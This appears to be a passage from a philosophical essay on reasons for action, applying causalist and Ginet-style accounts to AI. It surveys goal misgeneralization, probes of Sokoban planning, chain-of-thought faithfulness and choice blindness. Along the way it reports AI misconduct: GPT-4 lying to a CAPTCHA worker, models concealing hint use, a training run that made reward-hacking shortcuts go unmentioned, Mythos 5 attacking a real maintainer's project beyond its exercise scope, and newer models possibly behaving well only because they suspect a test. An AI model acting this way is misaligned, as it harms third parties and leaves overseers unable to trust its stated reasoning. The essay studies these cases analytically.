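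Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would collect them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorted levels by whether the two goals require different behaviour, and scored each policy on both goals. A policy that scores badly on the intended goal but well on the other is competently pursuing the other. Similarly, offering Joe a choice between opera and volume would help show whether he is trying to annoy his wife or scare the cat.

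CoinRun differs from Davidson's cases. Al wants both to get his lawn done and to get even, and we ask which of these desires he is acting on. But we don't know that the CoinRun network ever had anything like a desire for coins, so the experiment may have shown which aim it had rather than which of two aims it acted on.

Some newer experiments come closer to Al. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them in two successive stages. They then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first. The agents' preferences were surprisingly orderly. Each object got a score, and the chance of an agent's preferring A to B depended on the difference between their scores:

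P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)).

Two objects with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one the agent reaches, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring object a chance of about 73%. Scores were fitted to some of the pairs, and for about 90% of the others they correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. After the second stage, agents were still attracted to features they had learned to pursue in the first, even when the second goal lacked those features.

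An agent might learn to pursue first a red ring and then a black cross. If it now heads for a red cross, both the colour and the shape may be attracting it, and we can ask which one explains why it goes there. We could put a red object and a cross in separate corners and see which it prefers. From this we would learn how strongly each feature attracts it in general, but not whether only one of them made it go for the red cross, just as knowing how much Al cares about his lawn doesn't tell us why he is mowing it.

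### If the outcome were guaranteed

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of the intention with which an AI system acts, and relates it to the system's reasons for its choice. Roughly, a system intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the system had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but doesn't intend to destroy the car.

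Their main example is a system that recommends shows. A user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the system can infer which preference they have from past viewing. It can offer a comedy, a drama or an addictive show. The user watches if the show matches their taste or is addictive, and the system scores 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't.

A policy of matching the user's taste earns 1 on average. Always showing comedy earns

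0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

because the half of users who prefer drama switch off. Now suppose that users were certain to watch whatever came on. Always showing comedy would then earn 1 as well, and the system would lose nothing by ignoring their tastes. So by matching their tastes it intends to get them to watch. Showing everyone addictive content also earns 1, and the same reasoning implies that a system with this policy intends to get them to watch too. The two policies share an aim, though users might care a good deal which one they are getting.

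The full definition requires the smallest guarantee that would be enough. When the system's policy is compared with always showing comedy, only the drama lovers' watching needs a guarantee, because the comedy lovers would already be watching. The reverse holds for the comparison with always showing drama. Requiring the smallest guarantee excludes outcomes that the system couldn't affect. If a user falls asleep with a show running, the system scores its point, but it doesn't intend this "watching", which would have happened whatever it had recommended.

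The definition also allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would have been enough to make her give. If any two were guaranteed whether or not she gave, giving would add only the third, so she would keep her money. Suppose she would still give if only one were guaranteed. Each benefit then belongs to a pair that would stop her from giving if both were guaranteed, but not if only one were, so she intends all three. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but guaranteeing that as well would make no difference, so she doesn't intend to get it.

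Al's case is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting the lawn done is worth 1 to him, getting even is worth 1, and the effort of mowing subtracts 0.5. Mowing is then worth 1.5 and staying indoors 0. If the lawn were going to get done anyway, staying in would be worth 1, which is still less than 1.5. The same is true if he were going to get even anyway. Staying in would be better only if both were guaranteed, because it would then be worth 2. The definition therefore implies that he intends both, even if he is mowing only to get even.

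We could avoid this result by giving the tidy lawn no value on this occasion, but then the numbers would represent what is moving Al, which we were trying to find out, instead of what he wants. The definition works well for distinguishing a system's aims from the side effects of its actions, as with Bob. It doesn't seem to distinguish a reason that someone acted on from another that they had and would also have acted on.

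### When does behaviour reveal intention?

We can't directly observe what most trained systems value, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that mentions only behaviour. A system intends an outcome if it would behave differently if that outcome were already fixed. They prove that the two definitions agree under two assumptions. The system must maximise its expected utility however we change its situation. It must also prefer one policy to another only when it gains by doing so, so that it doesn't persist with an action that has become pointless.

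People often fail to meet the second assumption. A driver who has signalled at the same corner for ten years would probably signal even if everyone behind him already knew where he was going, but he may still be signalling to tell them. A tester also has to describe the situation as the system represents it and be able to try enough changes.

The test gives sensible results for CoinRun. When the coin is right in front of the player, the standard agent still goes to the end of the level, so it wasn't going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places stops heading for the end, so getting the coin was its reason for going there.

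Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. They instructed it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. In another case, a user asked it to translate instructions for making an explosive. It translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. Read literally, the test has the odd implication that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives.

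It is more likely that GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive in English. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions before, or the mention may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make the explosive. This problem is general, because it is hard to guarantee an outcome for a language model without telling it something, and almost anything one tells it may affect its answer in other ways.

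### A table and a planner

The behavioural definition doesn't require any particular process inside the system. To see whether it should, imagine a game on a five-by-five grid with a player, a coin and a gem, each on its own square. There are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 arrangements. One program, the planner, stores the word "coin" as its target, finds the shortest path to the coin and takes the first step. Another program is a table that lists a move for each arrangement. Somebody copied those moves from the planner, so the two programs behave identically in every arrangement.

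The planner and the table will give the same result on any behavioural test on the grid. If the planner intends to get the coin, so does the table. Interpretationists accept this sort of conclusion. According to *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), they hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view allows very simple creatures to have these states, and it doesn't require consciousness.

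But the two programs respond very differently to changes inside them. If we replace "coin" with "gem" in the planner, it heads for the gem from every position on the grid. The table has no such word, so we would have to rewrite every row where heading for the gem requires a different move, and changing one row would leave the others as they were. The planner's stored target explains what all its moves have in common, but to explain why the table's rows agree, we have to look outside the table, to the planner that somebody copied them from.

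This seems a good reason to say that only the planner goes left *because* the coin is there to get, while the table goes left because row 4,072 lists that move. A causalist can easily make this point, since the planner's target is among the causes of each of its moves. An interpretationist can correctly reply that this is a fact about how the programs work, which we can state without deciding which of them has intentions. But anyone who asks for the program's reason presumably wants to know what accounts for its moves, and the interpretationist would give the same answer whichever program was running.

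Real networks differ somewhat from both the table and the planner. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, an eight-by-eight board with four boxes and four targets has about 24 trillion arrangements even before we add walls. A network that solves unfamiliar levels therefore can't have stored an answer for every arrangement, but it might still rely on many rules of thumb that only look like planning from outside.

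### Changing the plan inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban. The network had no built-in planner or explicit model of how the game works. For each square of the board, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the player would step onto that square and from which direction. Other probes predicted which way a box would leave the square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network was representing its own future moves.

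Together, the probes' predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network also seemed to revise these routes. In some levels it started with an obvious route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps before moving, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

A plan we can read from a network's activity might still have no effect on its moves, just as the desire for the glasses has no effect in the causalists' example. To test this, the researchers changed the plan in levels they had built with a short route and a long one, where the network would normally take the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the network's activity for squares on the short route, and a pattern for heading the other way at the start of the long one. They counted an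 edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

In the last of the network's three layers, edits to the player's route succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for randomly generated patterns of similar strength. Edits to a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. In the first layer, edits to box routes succeeded only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random patterns. Results for the random patterns varied widely, so the exact gaps don't mean much, but the edits clearly had an effect.

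This is much better evidence than we have about Al, since nobody can replace his thought of a tidy lawn with a different one. It shows that the network's plan helps to steer its moves, but not what the plan is for. Both routes end with the boxes on their targets, so the researchers changed how the network would solve the level, not whether it was trying to solve it. Likewise, the woman reaching for her glasses would change her path to get round the lamp whether she wanted to read or to keep the glasses safe.

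*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) located the plan of a Sokoban network more precisely, in specific channels that carry the planned movements of the boxes and the player. Some of these channels hold plans for later, so plans for different boxes can cross the same squares at different times. Stopping these channels from carrying information from one step to the next caused most of the damage to long-term planning, and altering them changed the player's moves.

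Language models seem to do something similar on a small scale when they write rhyming couplets. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) altered models' activity at the end of the first line, which changed both the second line's rhyme and the words leading up to it. They found this in models as small as one billion parameters.

But a model can also contain information about the coming rhyme that has no effect on what it writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes this point about probes, and tests where the information has an effect by replacing activity at one position with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In some models, that position shifts from the last word of the first line to the line break after it. In others, it remains the last word throughout. Similarly, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that six models all represented what a user was trying to achieve with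 a message, even when the user hadn't said so, but varied in whether they acted on it. A model that represents the user's goal without acting on it is a little like the woman who knows that going in will wake her friend but doesn't go in for that reason.

A failed edit doesn't show that the model isn't using the information. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes could read information about a grid from a model that was navigating it, but changing a single layer didn't easily redirect the model, probably because the information was spread over many layers. A successful edit also doesn't show that the network normally works that way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that edits often put a network into states it wouldn't reach by itself, and that this can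 activate pathways it doesn't ordinarily use. Similarly, a surgeon can make a patient's arm rise with an electrode, but the patient may raise it in a different way.

### Could a policy meet Ginet's conditions?

Ginet's conditions are about people, and none of these studies applies them to AI systems, so the comparison is an inference. In his original account, the agent must have had a desire before acting, remember it, and intend this particular action to help satisfy it.

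The CoinRun agent doesn't seem to meet any of these conditions. It is a feedforward network, so it computes each move from what is on the screen and carries nothing over from one move to the next. Training did leave lasting traces in it, but a trace of past rewards is more like a habit than a memory of having wanted something. The same goes for the features that Brown and Young's agents kept pursuing after a second round of training. Causalists hold that a forgotten desire can still move someone, so they can easily say that an old goal still influences these agents, but Ginet's account gives us no way to say so.

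The CoinRun network contains something that resembles an idle attitude. One part of it, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to adjust the part that chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest estimates when the player was at the end wall, and that a coin there made no noticeable difference. Yet when the wall was permeable, the player went straight through it and never came back. Someone who looked only at the critic would have wrongly concluded that the player was trying to reach the wall.

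An estimate isn't an intention, so this is no counterexample to Ginet. But it is a problem for a simple causalism, because the critic's estimates are among the causes of the player's going right, having shaped the policy during training, yet they no longer guide the policy. A causalist should therefore say that an aim explains what a policy does only if the aim is guiding the policy now. Causalists had to say the same about people to deal with the climber.

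The Sokoban network is a better candidate, because it carries information forward and represents what it is about to do. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams describes five marks of an intention. It directs behaviour instead of describing the world, it can concern the distant future, it can be more or less abstract, it commits the agent to one course among several, and it shapes further planning. Williams applies these marks to language models and, according to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, concludes that some of their internal states resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. The Sokoban network's plan clearly directs behaviour, and it seems to some extent to commit the network to one course and shape further planning.

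The first mark is awkward for a noncausalist. A probe that predicts a network's next move might be detecting a plan or only a forecast. The natural way to tell which is to test whether the activity it detects helps to produce the move, so it is hard to identify an intention in a network without finding out what it causes. Ginet could answer, as he could for people, that an intention may have no effect on a particular occasion. Suppose that researchers disconnected the plan for a single game and the network made the same moves through some other route. He could say that the plan was still there and that the network still pushed the box left in order to clear a path. The researchers would almost certainly report that the network hadn't used its plan. But they would be explaining how the move came about, and Ginet doesn't think a reason explanation has to do that.

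A language model that writes out its plan fits his conditions best, and its plan is more explicit than anything a two-year-old has in mind when fetching a ball. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses a safety test in which GPT-4 had to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in writing first, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was one, and then deceived the worker. The goal was already in its instructions, the written reasoning referred to what it was about to say, and both remained in the text from which it generated its reply.

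Still, writing "I should do this in order to get that" is not the same as intending it, either for a model or for the politician who resolves to vote for the sake of the farmers. We could change the written plan and see whether the reply changed too. If it didn't, most people would conclude that the plan had not affected the reply, and Ginet would again have to say either that the model never had the intention or that the intention was enough to explain the reply anyway. Whether a model acted on the reasons it wrote down is a further question, which also arises for people.

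### Are these reasons at all?

Some philosophers would object that nothing inside these systems is a reason. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that neither main family of theories fits machine learning models. Causal theories leave it unclear how the states of such a model could amount to *treating* something as a point in favour of a decision. Interpretative theories require us to show the decision in a good light from the model's own point of view, and for that the model would need recognisable concerns and beliefs. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues disagree in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, arguing that it can be fitting to explain what an AI system does by its own practical reasons. They start from the fact that we use these systems because they work so well for us.

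Graff's objection is strongest against a model that only classifies, such as one that sorts scans into healthy and diseased. It less clearly applies to a network that plans a route, finds it blocked and picks another, because that network does something like counting the obstacle against the route. But it would be an exaggeration to say that the network has concerns, and if motivating reasons require concerns, then the plan explains the network's moves without being its reason for them.

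The answer depends largely on how demanding our notion of a mental state is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of what things are like and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. On these definitions, many AI systems have both. The planner on the five-by-five grid would have a desire for the coin, while the table apparently would not. By contrast, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites Davidson for the idea that agents act because of their mental states, and objects that we don't know that AI agents have any in the sense philosophers have usually meant.

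Researchers also disagree about whether these states must cause what the system does. *Active Inference* (2026) says they should, because the causal link lets us explain the action by them. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions the same causal view but uses a weaker test, calling an AI system an agent to the extent that it adapts its behaviour *as if* it had beliefs and goals. The lookup table would pass that test. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. This seems wiser, because the lookup table has the dispositions but no such representations, and an idle plan represents an action without disposing the system to perform it.

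Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, proposes a social test in which an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can give and ask for reasons. A chatbot might pass this test, but the CoinRun agent certainly wouldn't. However, being able to give reasons may have little to do with acting on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) holds that current language models arguably respond to reasons to some extent, but points out that a model can analyse a problem thoroughly in writing without starting to do anything about it. In animals, the ability to plan always comes with the ability to act.

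Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, rejects all talk of agency in language models. On this view, a model only turns inputs into probable outputs, and what those outputs are about comes from the people who made and use it. This fits the lookup table, whose maker copied its moves from something else, but it is harder to apply to CoinRun. The researchers wanted the player to get the coin and rewarded it for nothing else. If the network's aims came from them, it should have been going for the coin. Keshet could reply that the network has no aims, and that "going to the end of the level" is only our description of what it does. But that description predicts where the player will go next better than the one its makers had in mind.

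## When the stated reason is not the one that did the work: people and language models

We can't ask the CoinRun player why it runs past the coin, but people can say why they did something, and a language model will write an explanation when asked. If we could trust these explanations, Al could settle the question about his mowing by answering it. Psychologists have been testing people's explanations since the 1970s, and AI researchers now run similar tests on language models. The experimenters influence a choice in a way they control, then check whether the stated reason fits that influence.

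### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. They thought people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, relying mostly on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it.

*What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes the researchers' best-known study, in which they pretended to be running a consumer survey and asked passers-by to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and that nobody gave its position as a reason.

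These people may have been right about their reasons, even though position influenced their choices. Position wasn't one of their candidate reasons, since presumably none of them thought that being on the right counted in favour of a pair of stockings. It was only an explanatory reason, like Othello's jealousy. Someone who examined the pairs from left to right may have found that the last pair looked sheerer and chosen it for that reason. She would be mistaken about the stockings, and wouldn't know why they looked that way to her, but she would be right about her reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related criticism that sceptical readings of the study misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

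She may instead have picked the last pair for no reason and thought of the sheerness only when someone asked. We can't tell from the study which happened, because nobody asked her how the stockings looked before she chose. In either case, Davidson's theory doesn't imply that position was her reason, because it applies only to causes that are also candidate reasons.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

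Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect when people give reasons they couldn't have acted on. According to NEJM Clinician, 120 participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. Six times, the experimenter then showed them a face and asked why they had chosen it. In three of these cases, the experimenter had used sleight of hand to swap in the face they had rejected. Participants pointed out the swap 13% of the time. Otherwise they mostly accepted the face as their choice and explained what they liked about it.

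The researchers called this "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented it as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's work, which psychologists often cited but had stopped pursuing. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* mentions comparisons that found no significant difference between explanations for swapped choices and explanations for unswapped ones in how certain, specific and emotional they were.

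Swapping someone's choice is more revealing than offering them a row of identical stockings, as an example from Wu shows. Wu asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI-written answers, and sometimes showed them the rejected answer as if they had picked it. When the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, was shown the other one instead, and praised it for stating that Lucifer is the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. Only the rejected answer contained that statement, so it can't have been the participant's reason for choosing the answer about Venus. Non-causalists can accept this too. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps.

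But people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and asked which pairs were affected, participants identified 83% of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils, which widen when people are surprised, had widened at the swapped pictures whether or not they objected.

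Ten of these people never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the pictures they were shown. These eight were playing along rather than mistaken about why they had chosen a picture.

This probably doesn't explain all choice blindness. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as the 2005 study had, participants later picked out only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and some of those correct answers may have been guesses made with hindsight. Still, the low rate of objections in 2005 almost certainly overstates how often people sincerely give a reason they didn't have. Someone who sees a card apparently change in an experimenter's hand may also find it easier to doubt her memory than accuse him of a trick.

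People who miss a change to their answers may still remember what they originally thought. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. But when told that some ratings were wrong and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating only 3% of the time.

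### What someone intended at the time

All these experiments test the reasons people give after they have acted, whereas Ginet's condition concerns what they intend while acting. Suppose a participant points at a face, intending by this to pick the more attractive one, and a minute later says that she liked the earrings, though the face she pointed at had none. She still pointed at that face in order to pick the more attractive one. Her mistake is about why she found the face attractive, and finding a face attractive isn't an action, so Ginet's account doesn't have to explain it.

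Choice blindness therefore doesn't refute Ginet, but it weakens the evidence that anyone applying his account would normally rely on. To find out what the woman intended by going into her friend's room, we would usually ask her. If people can invent a reason within seconds and believe it, her answer is less reliable than we might have thought, and we need other evidence, such as whether she went to the bedside table. Causalists need such evidence too, since they also usually take people's word.

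This evidence is a bigger problem for Anscombe, because she held that people can't be mistaken about the reasons for which they act. She could reply that people have this knowledge while they are acting, and that the participants had lost it by the time they were asked. But they would have had to lose it remarkably fast and without noticing.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, tested people closer to the moment of action. They arranged for people to get the face they wanted through a movement that should have got them the other one. People rejected the face, often with great confidence, and doing so changed their later preferences. This suggests that people keep track of the movement they meant to make, and sometimes trust it more than their liking for a face. A causalist can point out that an intention held during the act has measurable effects here,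 but that intention is about where the hand should go. Al would push the mower along the same strip of grass for either of his reasons, so we couldn't tell from his intended movements which reason he acted on.

### Hints that change a model's answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. Unlike the explanations psychologists collect after people have chosen, this stated reasoning comes before the choice and so could have helped produce it.

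Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reason a language model gives for an answer need not be what produced it. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). This pushed the models towards answering (A), but their explanations generally argued for (A) on other grounds and didn't mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested newer models, trained to reason at length, by planting hints about the answer in the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that models in such tests used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged this in only a minority of cases.

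These models' position is more like Al's than the stocking shoppers'. A note saying that the answer is C is some evidence for C, so it is a candidate reason for answering C. The considerations the model writes down are also candidates.

Newer work suggests that how often models disclose a hint's influence depends heavily on whether one checks their reasoning or their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user. In only 0.5% did it do the reverse, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither place. In the remaining 32% or so it mentioned the hint in both, so the hint appeared in the reasoning in roughly 88% of cases. Most of the omissions were in the final answers, which makes these models look less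 like people who sincerely invent a reason and more like the participants who noticed a swap and carried on.

A model is also more likely to reveal that it used a hint if it has to write in order to use it. A hint that names the right letter can change the answer without any intermediate steps, but if the hint is a sum whose result corresponds to the letter, the model may need to work it out in writing. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compared both kinds of hint in eleven models and confirmed an earlier finding that written reasoning is revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. Similarly, someone can add two and three without showing her work, but if she multiplies two long numbers on paper, we can see how she did it.

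Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes this more exact by treating the prompt (*P*), the written reasoning (*C*) and the answer (*A*) as links in a chain:

*P* → *C* → *A*.

On this definition, reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning. If a hint changes the answer but the reasoning stays almost the same, the prompt *P* has affected the answer *A* directly, and the reasoning is a rationalisation even if it would have supported the answer.

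Causalists will like this definition, but it isn't evidence for causalism. The researchers chose to count only reasoning that makes a difference because they want to monitor models. A noncausalist can agree that monitoring requires this and still deny that making a difference is what makes a reason operative.

*Position* (2026) describes another test, which changes the factors described as decisive in the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as that reasoning implies it should. This test has the same problem as the example of Joe and his radio. A model might recommend a flat because it is cheap, but still recommend it at double the rent because it is next to the station. The test would count the original reasoning as unfaithful, even though it was accurate.

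### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as its designers intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any model that Google released.

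Discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

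The percentages are easier to compare if we suppose that the 26% rise was a rise in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start there would then be 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would go from about 11 to

0.364 × 126 ≈ 46,

while the number that the model mentioned would fall only from about 89 to 80. The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, not in how many shortcuts the model acknowledged. On these figures it still acknowledged most of them, but silent shortcuts became about four times as common.

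This is a problem for the view that the operative reason is the one that best fits what the agent says and does. Suppose Al learns to keep quiet about his grudge because his neighbour complains whenever he mentions it. He may go on mowing out of spite, although what he says now fits convenience better. A defender of the view who appeals to what Al would truthfully say has to rely on the motive he has learned to hide, rather than on what he actually says. The case poses no difficulty for Ginet, because a person can keep an intention to herself, or for causalists, because a desire can still move someone who no longer talks about it.

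Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Asking a model about a state that researchers put there

In a method called concept injection, researchers add a pattern that represents some concept to a language model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Psychologists can't do the equivalent with people, because they can't place a particular thought in someone's head. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey in which the pattern represented text in capital letters. The model's response referred to an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

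*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that in this work, the released models gave no false alarms in a hundred trials where nothing had been injected. But according to Wu, even the best models succeeded in only about 20% of attempts.

A model's report about its own state can be correct without being introspective. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires the state to causally influence the report, so that changing the state would change the report. This influence must stay inside the model. The condition fails if an injected concept makes the model write strangely and the model then infers from its own text that something is wrong, because any reader could make the same inference. The model must also have an internal representation of the state, rather than converting the state directly into words.

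Ginet could accept this causal requirement for noticing a desire, just as he could for remembering one, without giving up anything.

Some researchers doubt that models meet these standards. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that four open-weight models often mistook a manipulation of their text for a change to their internal activity, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The models may have detected that something was odd without being able to tell where. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the overall evidence is mixed. For example, one group found that models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

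*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state that affects a model's behaviour but hardly ever shows up in its reports. The researchers injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed what the model did. They could still read the pattern where the model forms its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Yet when they simply asked, the model reported the pattern no more often than in matched control trials, except in one test where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. Causalists have long supposed that a forgotten or unnoticed desire could move someone in this way. The experiment shows that a state can influence behaviour like this, but not that the state is a *reason* for what the model does, just as position influenced the choice of stockings without being a reason for it.

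Models may also fail to keep track of their own choices. Wu ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on fifteen models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. But the models could reread what they had written. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter, without reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly easier to mislead, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 51.7%. So at least some models seem to know what they preferred by rereading what they wrote, as a person with amnesia might consult a diary. If Ginet's condition about remembering a desire applied to such a model, we would have to decide whether this rereading counts as remembering.

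### A target that the model could say was real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's model Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI (2026), the model tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

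Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. This looks like part of why it went ahead, because nobody can harm a simulated person. To test this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Models on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue with the task or asked it about the maintainer.

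When asked after about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place.

When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. So the model was not ignoring the summary altogether, even though the information that its target was real did not stop it.

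Mythos 5 was presumably attacking in order to complete its task. Its claim that the target was simulated answers an objection to attacking, but doesn't give a reason for it. Similarly, if Al starts mowing at dawn and says that his neighbour is away, he is explaining why a reason against mowing doesn't apply. If he would have mowed at dawn even with her asleep next door, her absence didn't affect his decision, although what he said may have been true. The experiment suggests that the claim about simulation likewise made no difference to whether Mythos 5 attacked.

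This argument has a gap, because the edits changed the model's evidence but may not have changed what it assumed while working. In some runs it kept writing that the maintainer was simulated even though its summary contradicted this. Its answer to a direct question might not match the assumption it acted on. If so, that assumption could have guided its actions all along because the edits failed to remove it.

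Järviniemi and colleagues have evidence that the assumption came partly from the task. Mythos 5 often defended it with bad arguments, for instance that a maintainer whose project contained instructions for an AI assistant must be an AI. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task, though they say their evidence is indirect. On this account, pursuing the attack helped to produce the belief that excused it, much as someone who has decided to eat the last slice of cake may come to believe that nobody else wants it.

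Causalists can easily say that the belief was an effect of what the model was doing, and that if it contributed to the attack at all, it did so by removing an obstacle. Noncausalists can reach the same conclusion about the model's reason if they are willing to credit the model with intentions. Ginet could say that the model intended the attack to help complete the task, and that the maintainer's supposed unreality was no part of that intention. So the finding doesn't favour either side, though it does count against taking the model's written excuse at face value.

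The same report contains a case much closer to Davidson's problem, involving models that didn't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of samples, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and another newer model, Opus 5.5, in none. The newer models mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But they were also much more likely to write that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

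A model that suspects it is being tested has two possible reasons to hold back: an attack would be wrong, and somebody may be checking. Both reasons favour the same behaviour, so the low attack rates can't show which one led the model to hold back. The researchers say they therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. This matters in practice because only the first reason will still apply when the model is doing real work and nobody is testing it.

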